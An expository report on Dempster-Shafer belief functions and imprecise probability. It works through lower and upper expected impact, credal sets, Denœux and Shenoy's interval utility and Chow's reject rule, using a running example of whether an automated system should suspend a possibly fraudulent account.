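# Belief functions and random sets in automated decisions: acting only when the lower bound on impact is high enough

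## What is a belief function, and how does it differ from a probability?

A belief function describes uncertainty mathematically by assigning weight to sets of possible answers as well as to single answers. Ordinary probability theory gives each claim one number, while a belief function gives it a lower and an upper number. The lower number, called the belief, counts only the evidence that implies the claim. The upper number, called the plausibility, counts all the evidence compatible with it. Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed the idea, still widely called Dempster-Shafer theory, in the 1960s and 1970s. Engineers have since applied it to robotic perception, target tracking, medicine and auditing, as Denœux noted in *Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions* (2021).

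The lower number can be used to set a cautious policy for automated decisions. Suppose a system can block an account by itself. It could calculate the lowest average benefit of blocking that the evidence allows, block only if that figure is above a threshold, and otherwise defer, perhaps by passing the case to a person or gathering more evidence. This policy combines weights on sets from Dempster-Shafer theory, the practice of taking a minimum over many probability distributions from the study of imprecise probability, and the option to decline a case from research on classifiers with a reject option.

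### What a single number leaves out

A classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) might output 0.5 for the claim that an account is fraudulent. It may have learned from thousands of accounts with the same features, half of which were fraudulent. Or its training data may have contained no similar accounts, and it output 0.5 because it had no evidence either way. The output is the same in both cases, although checking the account further could be much more useful in one than in the other.

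Statisticians call the uncertainty in the first case aleatoric because it comes from chance in the outcome itself, and more data of the same kind will not remove it. The uncertainty in the second case is epistemic, which means it comes from a lack of knowledge and more evidence could reduce it. *Uncertainty modelling in AI and engineering* (Denœux, 2026) describes a classifier's aleatoric uncertainty as high for inputs where the classes overlap, and its epistemic uncertainty as high for inputs far from any training data. A classifier is calibrated if the event occurs in a share p of the cases to which it gives probability p. Calibration is a property of averages, so a calibrated classifier can still output 0.5 for both kinds of account.

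One old way to express ignorance is to give every possibility the same probability, but the result then depends on how finely the possibilities are divided. An analyst who knows nothing about an account and considers two answers, "legitimate" and "not legitimate", gives each 1/2. If she then divides the second answer into "fraudulent" and "hijacked", the probability that the account is legitimate drops to 1/3, even though she has learned nothing new about it. Denœux uses an abstract version of this case to argue that equal probabilities misstate ignorance. A Bayesian can fairly reply that nobody should use equal probabilities when the base rate of fraud is known. The objection still applies when no such rate exists, or when the new case looks unlike those used to calculate the rate.

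### Masses on sets of answers

The theory starts from a list of mutually exclusive answers to a question, exactly one of which is true. Shafer called this list the frame of discernment, or frame for short. In our running example, a classifier examines an account that may be fraudulent from the start (F), hijacked from a genuine owner (C) or legitimate (L), so the frame is Θ = {F, C, L}. Whoever draws up the list can get it wrong. For example, an account that its genuine owner has sold to a stranger fits none of the three answers well, and the omission won't show up in the calculations.

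A mass function m then spreads a total weight of one over the non-empty subsets of the frame:

$$m(\emptyset)=0,\qquad \sum_{A\subseteq\Theta} m(A)=1.$$

Mass on a set supports the set as a whole and carries no information about which member is true. For the account, let the masses be

$$m(\{F\})=0.6,\quad m(\{F,C\})=0.2,\quad m(\{F,C,L\})=0.1,\quad m(\{L\})=0.1.$$

The 0.2 on {F, C} represents evidence that something is wrong with the account, but that doesn't indicate whether the owner is the culprit or a victim. The 0.1 on the whole frame represents evidence that turned out to be uninformative. A probability distribution cannot represent either. It would have to split the 0.2 between F and C, and any split would add information that the classifier does not have.

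A murder case in Denœux's book shows where such numbers can come from. There are three suspects, Peter, John and Mary. A short-sighted witness reports seeing a man, but he is drunk 20% of the time. If he was sober, the murderer is Peter or John; if he was drunk, his report gives no information. So {Peter, John} gets mass 0.8 and the full set of suspects gets 0.2. The known probabilities are about whether the witness was sober, and the masses apply them to the question of who did it. Mary gets belief 0 and plausibility 0.2. The 0.2 is the chance that the testimony fails to clear her and is not evidence against her.

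Let S be a set of possible interpretations of the evidence, with known probabilities, and let Γ(s) be the set of answers that remain possible if interpretation s is correct. The mass of a set A is the total probability of all s for which Γ(s) = A. *A Logic of Uncertain Interpretation* (2025) reaches the same account from formal logic, where mass is the conditional probability that a given interpretation of a statement is correct.

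Mathematicians call an object like Γ a random set, meaning a chance process whose outcome is a set instead of a single value. On a finite frame, the distribution of a random set is exactly a mass function. Denœux warns that the name can mislead, because the true answer is a single element that need not have been selected at random. Chance applies only to what the evidence means.

### Belief and plausibility

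The belief in a claim A adds up the mass of every set that lies inside A, and the plausibility adds up the mass of every set that overlaps A:

$$Bel(A)=\sum_{B\subseteq A} m(B),\qquad Pl(A)=\sum_{B\cap A\neq\emptyset} m(B).$$

A set that does not overlap A lies outside it, so the plausibility of a claim is one minus the belief that the claim is false. For fraud, only {F} lies inside the claim, so the belief is 0.6. The sets {F}, {F, C} and {F, C, L} all contain F, so the plausibility is 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9. For a legitimate account, the belief is 0.1 and the plausibility is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The full table follows.

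| Claim | Mass | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| F (fraudulent) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| C (hijacked) | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| L (legitimate) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| F or C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| F or L | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| C or L | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| F, C or L | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

Beliefs do not add up the way probabilities do. The belief that the account is either fraudulent or hijacked is 0.8, although the separate beliefs are 0.6 and 0. Likewise, the belief in fraud and the belief in its absence add up to 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. The remaining 0.3 is the mass on sets that contain F along with something else. A single probability cannot express this gap between belief and plausibility.

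The four masses determine everything in the table, and they can be recovered from the beliefs. For example, the mass on {F, C} is the belief in "F or C" minus the beliefs in F and in C, which is 0.8 − 0.6 − 0 = 0.2. A belief function can take more numbers to specify than a probability, because a frame of n answers has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets that might carry mass, which is seven for three answers and 1,023 for ten.

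When all the mass sits on single answers, belief and plausibility coincide for every claim, and the belief function is an ordinary probability distribution. At the opposite extreme, total ignorance, all the mass sits on the whole frame. Every claim short of the whole frame then has belief 0, and every claim except the impossible one has plausibility 1. Dividing "not legitimate" into two finer answers does not change the belief or plausibility of "legitimate". The classifier from the beginning, which gave two accounts the same score of 0.5 for different reasons, could now give them different outputs. The account with many look-alikes, half of them frauds, would get a belief and plausibility of 0.5, and the account unlike any other would get an interval from 0 to 1.

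### The probabilities that fit the masses

There is another way to look at the same numbers. Suppose somebody insists on an ordinary probability distribution and therefore divides the mass of each set among its members, in whatever proportions he likes. Every way of dividing gives one distribution, and the collection of all of them is the credal set. It contains exactly those distributions P that respect the bounds, with P(A) ≥ Bel(A) for every claim A. The bounds are also tight, as Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, sets out:

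$$Bel(A)=\min_{P} P(A),\qquad Pl(A)=\max_{P} P(A),$$

with P ranging over the credal set.

In the account example, the credal set is a four-sided region. Its corners, written as probabilities of F, C and L in that order, are (0.9, 0, 0.1), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.8, 0, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The first corner comes from assigning all the loose mass to fraud, and the last from assigning the 0.2 to hijacking and the 0.1 to legitimacy. The set is convex, meaning that every mixture of the four corners also belongs to it.

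Someone who needs a single distribution can divide each mass equally among the members of its set. The result is the pignistic probability (from the Latin for a wager):

$$p(x)=\sum_{A\ni x}\frac{m(A)}{|A|},$$

where |A| is the number of answers in A. Fraud gets 0.6 + 0.2/2 + 0.1/3, about 0.73, and the other two answers get about 0.13 each. Philippe Smets proposed that people should hold their beliefs as belief functions but bet with pignistic probabilities. As Denœux recounts, his reason was that anyone who bets at odds that break the rules of probability can fall victim to a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. But the equal split brings back the dependence on how the list is drawn up. Divide "hijacked" into "hijacked by a stranger" and "hijacked by a relative", let every set that contained C contain both, and the pignistic probability of fraud falls from 0.73 to 0.69. Its belief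 and plausibility remain at 0.6 and 0.9.

*Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* states that every belief function is a lower probability, meaning the lowest value over some set of distributions, but some lower probabilities are not belief functions. Denœux illustrates this with two tosses of a fair coin, where the second toss may depend on the first in an unknown way. Let A be heads on the first toss and B heads on the second, each with probability 1/2. The lowest possible probability of at least one head is also 1/2, since the two tosses might always match, and the lowest probability of two heads is 0, since they might always differ. A belief function has to satisfy Bel(A or B) ≥ Bel(A) + Bel(B) − Bel(A and B), which here would require 1/2 to be at least 1. So a cautious decision maker could work with sets of probabilities that no mass function describes. Belief functions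 are less general, but they make the arithmetic easy, including for expected impact, the average value of acting compared with deferring.

### From Dempster to Shafer

*Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping* (Dempster, 1967) introduced the central construction. The mapping Γ sends each point of one space to a set of points in another, and so turns a probability on the first space into upper and lower probabilities on the second. Dempster was working on statistical inference, particularly R. A. Fisher's disputed attempt to get probabilities for an unknown parameter from the data without assuming any beforehand.

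Shafer began studying these articles intensively in the summer of 1971, as a doctoral student. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (2016), he recalls that their calculus of belief came to interest him more than the statistics. He decided to reserve the word "probability" for objective chances and renamed Dempster's lower probabilities "degrees of belief". His book *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* appeared in 1976. It covered only finite frames, which made it accessible to engineers and artificial intelligence researchers, and it gave prominence to Dempster's rule for combining independent pieces of evidence. Shafer thinks part of its appeal was that it represents ignorance as zero belief on both sides of a question. The book contained no method for making decisions. Shafer wrote a paper on that in 1982, but it stayed unpublished for over thirty years, and other researchers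 proposed their own methods.

### Two readings of the same number

Shafer interprets a degree of belief as a measure of the strength of the evidence, by comparison with a standard example such as a witness who is reliable with a known probability. A belief of 0.6 in fraud means that the evidence for fraud is as strong as the word of a witness who is reliable 60% of the time. This interpretation does not assume that fraud has an unknown true probability for which 0.6 is a lower bound.

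The other reading takes the credal set literally. It assumes that some probability distribution over the answers is the right one, and that the evidence narrows it down without singling it out. This is closer to Dempster's own model, in which, as *The Transferable Belief Model and Other Interpretations of Dempster-Shafer's Model* (2013) stresses, a probability distribution over the answers exists. Reviewers of the 1976 book often wanted to read it in much the same way. Shafer answered that one can build a theory on lower bounds, and that Peter Walley later did so under the name of imprecise probabilities, but that it is a different theory. Cuzzolin (2024), in *Reasoning with random sets*, still lists the correct interpretation of belief functions among the open problems, and favours a third account in which they describe observations that are themselves sets.

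Both readings give 0.6 and 0.9 for the account, but they can give different results when new information arrives. Suppose an investigator rules out hijacking. On the evidence reading, the 0.2 that pointed to "F or C" now points to F alone, and the belief in fraud rises to 0.8. On the lower-bound reading, one updates every distribution in the credal set and takes the lowest result. The corner (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) gives that result, 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, because it assigns the 0.2 for "F or C" to hijacking, which has now been ruled out. The plausibility is 0.9 on both readings. A system that blocks accounts only when the lower figure exceeds 0.78 would block this one on the evidence reading and defer on the lower-bound reading.

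The lower-bound rule relies mainly on the second reading. Its lowest expected impact is a minimum over probability distributions, and that minimum is informative about long-run results only if the credal set contains a distribution that describes the cases the system will handle. This is a stronger commitment than Shafer's. If accounts with these masses turn out to be fraudulent 40% of the time, the interval from 0.6 to 0.9 is wrong, and a badly trained classifier can produce such an interval without violating the definitions.

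## How do you compute the lowest and highest expected impact of an action?

The impact d of an action is its value minus the value of the fallback in the same state of the world. In the running example, the action is to suspend the account immediately, and the fallback is to wait while a person looks into it. If the account is fraudulent (F), suspending it is 10 units better than waiting, so d(F) = 10. If it is hijacked (C), suspending it is only 2 units better, because this stops the thief but also locks out the owner, so d(C) = 2. If it is legitimate (L), suspending it is 20 units worse, so d(L) = −20.

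We can measure impact in dollars or any other unit that makes sense to average, meaning that a sure gain of 5 is as good as an even chance of 10 or nothing. If we had a single probability distribution over the three answers, the expected impact would be an ordinary weighted average. The mass function in the example puts some weight on sets of more than one answer, so there is a range of possible averages, and we need the lowest and the highest.

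### The worst and the best case within each set

The method is to go through the sets that carry mass. For the lower bound, find the worst impact within each set, multiply it by the mass of the set, and add up the results. For the upper bound, use the best impact instead:

$$\underline{E}(d)=\sum_{A\neq\emptyset} m(A)\,\min_{\omega\in A} d(\omega),\qquad \overline{E}(d)=\sum_{A\neq\emptyset} m(A)\,\max_{\omega\in A} d(\omega).$$

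Here A runs over the non-empty sets of answers and ω over the answers in A. The account has four sets with mass:

| Set | Mass | Worst impact | Best impact | Mass × worst | Mass × best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {F} | 0.6 | 10 | 10 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| {F, C} | 0.2 | 2 | 10 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| {F, C, L} | 0.1 | −20 | 10 | −2.0 | 1.0 |
| {L} | 0.1 | −20 | −20 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Total | 1.0 | | | 2.4 | 7.0 |

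The expected impact of suspending the account therefore lies between 2.4 and 7.0. Both figures are averages, so the actual impact can be lower than 2.4. If the account turns out to be legitimate, suspending it causes a loss of 20.

The pignistic probability gives a single expected impact between the bounds. It splits each set's mass equally among the outcomes in the set, so the calculation uses each set's average impact instead of its worst or best. The averages are 10 for {F}, 6 for {F, C}, about −2.7 for the whole frame and −20 for {L}, and their weighted sum is about 4.9.

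*Making Decisions with Belief Functions* (Strat, 2013) illustrates the bounds with a carnival wheel that has ten equal sectors. Four sectors show $1, two show $5, two show $10 and one shows $20. The last is hidden, and the player knows only that it carries one of the same four amounts. The hidden sector therefore puts a mass of 0.1 on the set of all four amounts. The expected winnings are $5.50 if it carries $1 and $7.40 if it carries $20. A spin costs $6 and not playing is worth $0, so the expected impact of playing lies between −$0.50 and +$1.40.

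To calculate a single expected value, the player has to assume something about the hidden sector. If all four amounts are equally likely, the expected winnings are $6.30 and the game is worth playing. If the hidden sector follows the same distribution as the nine visible ones, the expected winnings are exactly $6.00 and the player expects to break even. Strat points out that the hawker, given the choice, would have put $1 there, and that a friend of the player would have put $20. The lower bound is the expected value if the hawker chooses everything the player doesn't know, and the upper bound is the expected value if the friend does.

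### What happens when the evidence gets weaker

Suppose an engineer learns that one of the fraud signals for the account may be faulty, and moves 0.2 of the mass from {F} to the whole frame. The masses are now 0.4 on {F}, 0.2 on {F, C}, 0.3 on {F, C, L} and 0.1 on {L}. The bounds become

$$\underline{E}(d)=4.0+0.4-6.0-2.0=-3.6,\qquad \overline{E}(d)=4.0+2.0+3.0-2.0=7.0.$$

The upper bound does not change, because the 0.2 moved from fraud to the whole frame, where the best case is still fraud. The lower bound falls by 6 units, because the 0.2 is now multiplied by −20 instead of +10. The pignistic expectation falls from 4.9 to 2.4, so a system that suspends whenever this single best estimate is above zero would still suspend the account. A system that requires the lower bound to be above zero would have suspended it before the engineer's discovery but would now defer.

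Unlike the bounds, the pignistic expectation also depends on how the list of answers is drawn up, because it splits each set's mass equally among the answers in that set. If an analyst splits "legitimate" into ten kinds of customer, all with an impact of −20, the original masses still give bounds of 2.4 and 7.0, but the pignistic expectation drops from 4.9 to 3.6. Denœux cites a result by Wilson that, across all possible ways of refining the list, the pignistic expectation ranges from the lower expectation to the upper one.

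### Why the sums are the extremes over the credal set

The calculation never mentions probability distributions, yet it gives exactly the smallest and largest expected impact over the credal set. The proof is short, and it relies on the fact that every distribution in the credal set comes from dividing the mass of each set among its members. Write a(ω, A) for the part of m(A) that goes to the answer ω. The expected impact under the resulting distribution P is

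$$E_P(d)=\sum_{A\neq\emptyset}\;\sum_{\omega\in A} a(\omega,A)\,d(\omega)\;\;\ge\;\;\sum_{A\neq\emptyset} m(A)\min_{\omega\in A} d(\omega).$$

The inequality holds because no division of m(A) among the members of A gives a lower expected impact than assigning all of it to the worst member. We can do this for every set at once, since how we divide one mass doesn't restrict how we divide another, and the inequality then becomes an equality. The lowest expected impact is therefore the average of the worst impact in each set, weighted by the sets' masses. The same argument with the best members gives the upper bound.

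For the account, the worst division gives the 0.2 on {F, C} to hijacking and the 0.1 on the whole frame to legitimacy. The result is the distribution (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) for F, C and L, one of the four corners of the credal set from the previous section. Its expected impact is 6.0 + 0.4 − 4.0 = 2.4, and the other three corners give 4.0, 4.6 and 7.0. Checking every corner would always work, but a credal set can have a great many of them. With a mass function, one pass through the sets is enough, whereas credal sets that do not come from one generally require solving an optimisation problem.

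A different route to the same number uses the beliefs directly. Start from the worst impact, −20. The next level up is 2, a step of 22, and the belief that the impact is at least 2 is the belief in "F or C", which is 0.8. The last step, from 2 to 10, is 8 units, and the belief that the impact reaches 10 is the belief in F, which is 0.6. The total is

$$-20+22\times 0.8+8\times 0.6=2.4.$$

With plausibilities of 0.9 at both steps, the result is 7.0. Mathematicians call this stepwise sum a Choquet integral. It is practical because a system needs only the beliefs in a few nested claims of the form "the impact is at least this much", and can ignore the rest of the mass function. If an action is worth 1 when a claim is true and 0 otherwise, its lower expected value is the belief in the claim, so belief is a special case of lower expected value.

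The lowest expected impact, 2.4, can also be interpreted without a credal set. In Shafer's interpretation, each possible meaning of the evidence guarantees a minimum impact, and 2.4 is the average of those minimums.

### Bounding the difference

So far the impacts came ready-made as differences. A designer is more likely to start from two separate lists, one for the value of suspending and one for the value of waiting. The following values give the same impacts as before:

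| | F | C | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend | 6 | −10 | −20 |
| Wait | −4 | −12 | 0 |
| Impact | 10 | 2 | −20 |

The lower bound on the expected value of suspending minus that of waiting is 2.4. Computing bounds for each row separately and then subtracting gives 0.8, which is too low by 1.6. The expected value of suspending lies between −2.4 and 3.4, and the expected value of waiting lies between −6.0 and −3.2, so the lowest value of suspending minus the highest value of waiting is −2.4 + 3.2 = 0.8.

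The error comes entirely from the 0.2 on {F, C}. Within that set, suspending does worst if the account is hijacked and waiting does best if it is fraudulent, so the subtraction treats the same account as hijacked when evaluating suspending and as fraudulent when evaluating waiting. In terms of the credal set, it evaluates suspending under the distribution (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and waiting under (0.8, 0, 0.2). Each distribution is possible, but they can't both be correct. Taking the difference within each state before taking the minimum evaluates both options under the same distribution.

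Subtracting one lower bound from the other goes wrong in the opposite direction. It gives −2.4 + 6.0 = 3.6, which would credit suspending with 1.2 units more than the evidence guarantees. In general, for two options X and Y,

$$\underline{E}(X)-\overline{E}(Y)\;\le\;\underline{E}(X-Y)\;\le\;\underline{E}(X)-\underline{E}(Y).$$

All three quantities are equal when the fallback is worth the same in every state, which is why subtracting a flat $6 from the winnings on the carnival wheel caused no error. In an automated system, the fallback's value is rarely constant, because the loss from waiting usually depends on what is wrong.

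The error can be large enough to reverse the answer. In an example by Denœux, an investor compares stocks whose payoffs depend on which of three economic scenarios occurs. One stock pays 49, 70 or 2, and another pays 4, 96 or 1. The masses are 0.4 on the first scenario, 0.2 on the first two together, 0.1 on the third and 0.3 on all three. Separate bounds put the first stock's expected payoff at no less than 30.2 and the second's at no more than 49.7, which suggests that switching to the first could cost 19.5 on average. Bounding the difference directly gives an expected gain of at least 5.1. The first stock therefore has the higher expected payoff under every distribution in the credal set, but you can't tell this from the separate intervals because they overlap heavily.

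### When the state is known but the outcome is not

The formulas assume that each state leads to one definite impact, which is often unrealistic. Suspending a legitimate account might do 10 units of harm if the customer hardly uses it and 30 if somebody's wages depend on it, and the designer may not know which case is more common.

Denœux handles such cases by letting an action lead from a state to a set of consequences. The mass on a set of states then moves to the set of all consequences that any of those states could produce. Even the mass on a single known state can end up on several outcomes. The lower bound takes the worst consequence in each of the resulting sets and the upper bound takes the best. If the impact for a legitimate account is either −30 or −10, the bounds for suspending become

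$$\underline{E}=6.0+0.4-3.0-3.0=0.4,\qquad \overline{E}=6.0+2.0+1.0-1.0=8.0.$$

The interval was 4.6 units wide and is now 7.6 units wide, although the evidence about the account has not changed.

Consequences are often vague in this way because the frame is too coarse. We could get the same bounds by splitting L into "legitimate and little used" and "legitimate and heavily used", with impacts of −10 and −30, and assigning every mass that was on L to the pair. The finer frame is safer if the same hidden fact also affects the fallback. For example, both suspending an account and leaving it under review may do more harm if the account is heavily used. With two separate sets of consequences, the calculation could pair the impact of suspending a heavily used account with the impact of reviewing a little-used one, which is the mistake described in the previous section. Once the fact is part of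 the state, the designer can take the difference between the impacts of the action and the fallback in each state.

### A narrower interval built from preferences

To compute the lower bound, you assume the worst about everything the evidence leaves open. Many people are less pessimistic than that but still care about ambiguity. In *An interval-valued utility theory for decision making with Dempster-Shafer belief functions*, Denœux and Shenoy (2020) start from assumptions about such a person's preferences and derive a different interval.

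Denœux and Shenoy start from the classical theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who measured the value of an outcome by comparing it with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes available. If someone is indifferent between an outcome and a 70% chance of the best, the outcome has a utility of 0.7. Denœux and Shenoy extend the comparison to sets of outcomes. For example, suppose a person knows only that a prize is either $100 or $0. She prefers it to a known chance of winning $100 if that chance is 20% or less, prefers the known chance if it is 30% or more, and cannot choose in between. The unknown prize then has a utility of 0.2 to 0.3, while the standard bounds would be 0 and 1.

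To turn such comparisons into a general theory, they make six assumptions:

- The person can rank all single outcomes.
- She judges a gamble whose prizes are other gambles by the overall mass function that results when Dempster's rule combines the stages.
- Every set of outcomes is as good to her as some reference gamble, which may leave part of its mass undecided between the best and the worst outcome. For single outcomes, no mass stays undecided.
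- Her preferences are transitive, but she need not be able to compare every pair of gambles.
- Swapping a set of outcomes for its equivalent reference gamble makes no difference to her.
- She prefers one reference gamble to another exactly when it gives the best outcome at least as much belief and at least as much plausibility.

It follows that the utility of any gamble is an interval, whose ends are the mass-weighted averages of the ends for the individual sets. Nothing so far places it inside the standard bounds. For that they need a seventh assumption, dominance: if both the worst and the best outcome of one set are at least as good as those of another, the person likes the first set at least as much. Each set then has a lower and an upper value somewhere between its worst and best members. In the simplest version, two constants α ≤ β fix how far up from the worst member these values lie,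 and the interval for the gamble is

$$\big[\,\underline{E}+\alpha(\overline{E}-\underline{E}),\;\;\underline{E}+\beta(\overline{E}-\underline{E})\,\big].$$

With α = 0 and β = 1, this interval equals the standard one. Denœux and Shenoy's 2019 preprint of the same title puts the weights on the worst outcome instead, which must be a slip because it would place the lower end of the interval above the upper end. If we treat the impacts in the running example as utilities and use α = 0.2 and β = 0.3 from the unknown-prize example, suspending the account gets an interval from about 3.3 to 3.8, well inside the standard interval of 2.4 to 7.0.

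The dominance assumption implies that someone should be indifferent between an unknown prize from {$0, $1, $1,000} and one from {$0, $999, $1,000}, although most people would surely prefer the second. Denœux and Shenoy defend the assumption with an example of four states about which nothing is known. An action that pays $0, $1, $1,000 and $1,000 in the four states has the first set of outcomes, and it is never worse than an action that pays $0, $0, $999 and $1,000, which has the second set. But an action that pays $0, $1, $1 and $1,000 also has the first set, and it is never better than an action that pays $0, $999, $1,000 and $1,000, which has the second. A strict preference for either set would therefore sometimes favour an action that is never better and sometimes worse than the alternative.

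The argument relies on the earlier assumption that two actions are equally good whenever they lead to the same masses on outcomes. Someone who can see the states has no reason to accept that assumption here. The state-by-state differences are 0, 1, 1 and 0 in favour of the first action in one pair, and 0, 998, 999 and 0 in favour of the second action in the other. Bounding the difference therefore gets both comparisons right, because it uses information that the sets of outcomes alone do not contain.

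The theory describes fairly well how people choose. It can explain why many people would rather bet on a colour with a known share of the balls in an urn than on one with an unknown share, a pattern Daniel Ellsberg made famous. It also allows for people who prefer the unknown share when the known one is tiny. But the fit is weak evidence for the theory, because the constants that produce these choices can vary from person to person. Denœux and Shenoy concede that one of the experiments they discuss cannot test their intervals, because the participants had no way to report that they were unable to choose.

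The narrower interval no longer guarantees that the expected impact is at least its lower end, which matters more for an automated system. The credal set for the account still contains a distribution under which suspending it has an expected impact of only 2.4, and the lower end of 3.3 reflects somebody's tolerance for ambiguity. Denœux and Shenoy would not see this as a defect, because they consider the credal set interpretation of belief functions incompatible with Dempster's rule and reject it. They also suggest using the standard bounds as conservative estimates when nobody can supply α and β, as when a system has no owner whose attitude to ambiguity it should copy.

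### Errors in the impact values

All of these calculations take the impacts as given. The lower bound is a minimum over probability distributions, so it accounts for uncertainty about which answer is true, but not for errors in estimating the harm of a wrong suspension.

The worst distribution, which gives F, C and L weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, shows how much such errors matter. For small errors, the lower bound falls by 0.2 for each unit by which the designer has understated the harm to a legitimate customer, and by 0.6 for each unit by which the designer has overstated the benefit of stopping a fraud. The bound drops from 2.4 to zero if the true harm figure is −32 instead of −20, or if the true benefit is 6 instead of 10. If every impact is correct to within some margin, the lower bound is correct to within the same margin, because the masses add up to one. A designer who can state honest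 ranges for the impacts can treat them as sets of consequences and let the bounds widen, though the ranges can still be wrong.

Shafer doubted that such exact values exist. According to Denœux, he argued that valuing an outcome involves hidden judgements of probability about what happens next. For example, how much a new car is worth to someone depends on how likely she is to lose her licence or become too ill to drive. Similarly, the −20 for suspending a legitimate account already averages over whether the customer complains, leaves or misses a rent payment, and the mass function on F, C and L contains no information about those events. Shafer proposed replacing utilities with goals that the decision maker consciously adopts, and scoring actions by the belief and plausibility that they achieve those goals. Somebody still has to choose weights for the goals. Denœux and Shenoy's intervals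 do not solve the problem either, because their theory gives each individual outcome an exact value and allows an interval only for sets of two or more outcomes.

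## What does it mean to act only when the lower bound clears a threshold?

The evidence about the account puts the expected impact of suspending it between 2.4 and 7.0. To turn such an interval into a decision, a designer chooses a threshold t, in the same units as the impacts, and the system follows the lower-bound rule:

$$\text{act if } \underline{E}(d)>t,\qquad \text{reject the action if } \overline{E}(d)<t,\qquad \text{defer otherwise.}$$

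With t = 0, the system suspends the account. With t = 3, it defers because the threshold lies inside the interval, and with t = 8, it rejects suspension.

Zero is the natural threshold, since the impact already subtracts what the fallback would achieve. A designer might set it higher to allow for errors in the impact values. For example, if every impact is correct to within 3 units, a computed bound above 3 means the true bound is above zero.

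Rejecting and deferring look the same to the customer at first, because the account stays open either way, but new evidence can affect them differently. Suppose new evidence only makes the old evidence more specific, by moving mass from a set to smaller sets inside it. The lower bound then cannot fall, and the upper bound cannot rise. A deferred action might therefore still clear the threshold, but a rejected action stays rejected, so gathering this kind of evidence for it would be a waste.

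### Choosing the next check

Suppose the engineer who doubts one of the fraud signals moves 0.1 of the mass from {F} to the whole frame, instead of 0.2. The masses are then 0.5 on {F}, 0.2 on {F, C}, 0.2 on the whole frame and 0.1 on {L}, and the bounds are −0.6 and 7.0. The lower bound is just below a threshold of zero, so the system defers.

The interval is 7.6 units wide. The mass on {F, C} accounts for 1.6 units (0.2 times the 8 units between its best and worst impacts), and the mass on the whole frame accounts for the other 6.0. Finding out whether the owner is the culprit or a victim could therefore raise the lower bound by at most 1.6, while investigating the uninformative evidence could raise it by up to 6.0. Either could be enough to justify suspension, but investigating the uninformative evidence is the better check if both take the same effort.

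*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) proposes a similar use of deferral for AI agents that rely on stored memories, which may be out of date. The agent keeps a set of possible states of the world that contains the true state with at least a stated probability, such as 95%. It acts only if the action is safe in every state in the set. Otherwise it looks for an easy check that would rule out the states blocking the action, and falls back if no check is worth making. For example, an agent that remembers a folder as disposable would first check whether the folder has since become shared.

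This is a simpler version of the lower-bound rule, using a single set with no weights inside it. If the set contains the true state 95% of the time, the agent takes an unsafe action at most 5% of the time. In Akewar and Ranjan's simulator, an agent that acted on the single most plausible state was unsafe in 41.2% of episodes. Requiring safety in every remaining state cut this to 2.5%, but the agent then fell back in 52.8% of episodes. When it could also make up to two checks, it never fell back and was unsafe in 2.6% of episodes. These results come from favorable conditions, since the list of candidate states always included the true one and the checks always gave correct answers. If the list sometimes omits the true state, the omission rate adds to the 5% limit.

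### How much belief is enough?

Many automated decisions depend on a single claim. Let G be the gain from acting if the claim is true and L the size of the loss if it is false (so L no longer stands for a legitimate account). Some mass supports the claim, some supports its negation and the rest is undecided. In the worst case all the undecided mass goes to the negation, so

$$\underline{E}(d)=G\cdot Bel-L\,(1-Bel),$$

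where Bel is the belief in the claim. This is above zero exactly when

$$Bel>\frac{L}{G+L}.$$

The system rejects the action when the plausibility of the claim is below L/(G + L), which follows from the same steps with the undecided mass counted for the claim instead of against it. It defers when belief is below that figure and plausibility is above it. If the threshold is t instead of zero, the figure becomes (L + t)/(G + L).

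Suppose that suspending a hijacked account were as harmful as suspending a legitimate one, so that only fraud justified it. With G = 10 and L = 20, the system would need a belief in fraud above 0.667 to suspend the account. The original masses give fraud a belief of 0.6 and a plausibility of 0.9, so the system would defer. A system that used only the pignistic probability of fraud, 0.73, would suspend the account. In the actual example, suspending a hijacked account is slightly beneficial, so the impact has three levels, and no threshold on a single belief can replace calculating the lower bound.

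The required belief doesn't change with the amount of data, but a given frequency produces more belief when it comes from more cases. Utkin and Augustin (2005), in *Decision making under incomplete data using the imprecise Dirichlet model*, analyse a method that gives each state a mass of n/(N + s), where n is the number of times it occurred in N past cases. The remaining mass, s/(N + s), goes to the whole frame, so s works like a number of unseen cases. With s = 2, if three out of four similar accounts were fraudulent, the belief in fraud is 3/6 = 0.5, and the system defers. If fifteen out of twenty were, the belief is 15/22, or about 0.68, and the system suspends the account.

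### Chow's rule

Before anyone applied belief functions to declining hard cases, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best way to trade errors against refusals when the probabilities are known. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and declining has a loss of c, which is less than 1/2. If the probability of the positive class is p, answering "positive" has an expected loss of 1 − p. This is less than c when p > 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-class rule, which answers "positive" if p > 1 − c, answers "negative" if p < c, and declines in between.

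The threshold is the same as in the derivation above. Compared with declining, a right answer reduces the loss by c and a wrong one increases it by 1 − c, so G = c, L = 1 − c and L/(G + L) = 1 − c. The lower-bound rule compares this threshold with a belief, whereas Chow's rule uses a probability. The two rules are identical when all the mass is on single answers.

They can decline the same case for different reasons. (The classification literature calls declining "rejection", but in this report rejecting means ruling out an action.) Let c = 0.2, and take the two accounts from the first section that both scored 0.5. For the account with many look-alikes, answering either "fraudulent" or "not fraudulent" has an impact of exactly 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.3, so both answers are worse than declining. For the account unlike any other, the impact of either answer lies between −0.8 and 0.2, so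 more evidence might show that one of them is worthwhile.

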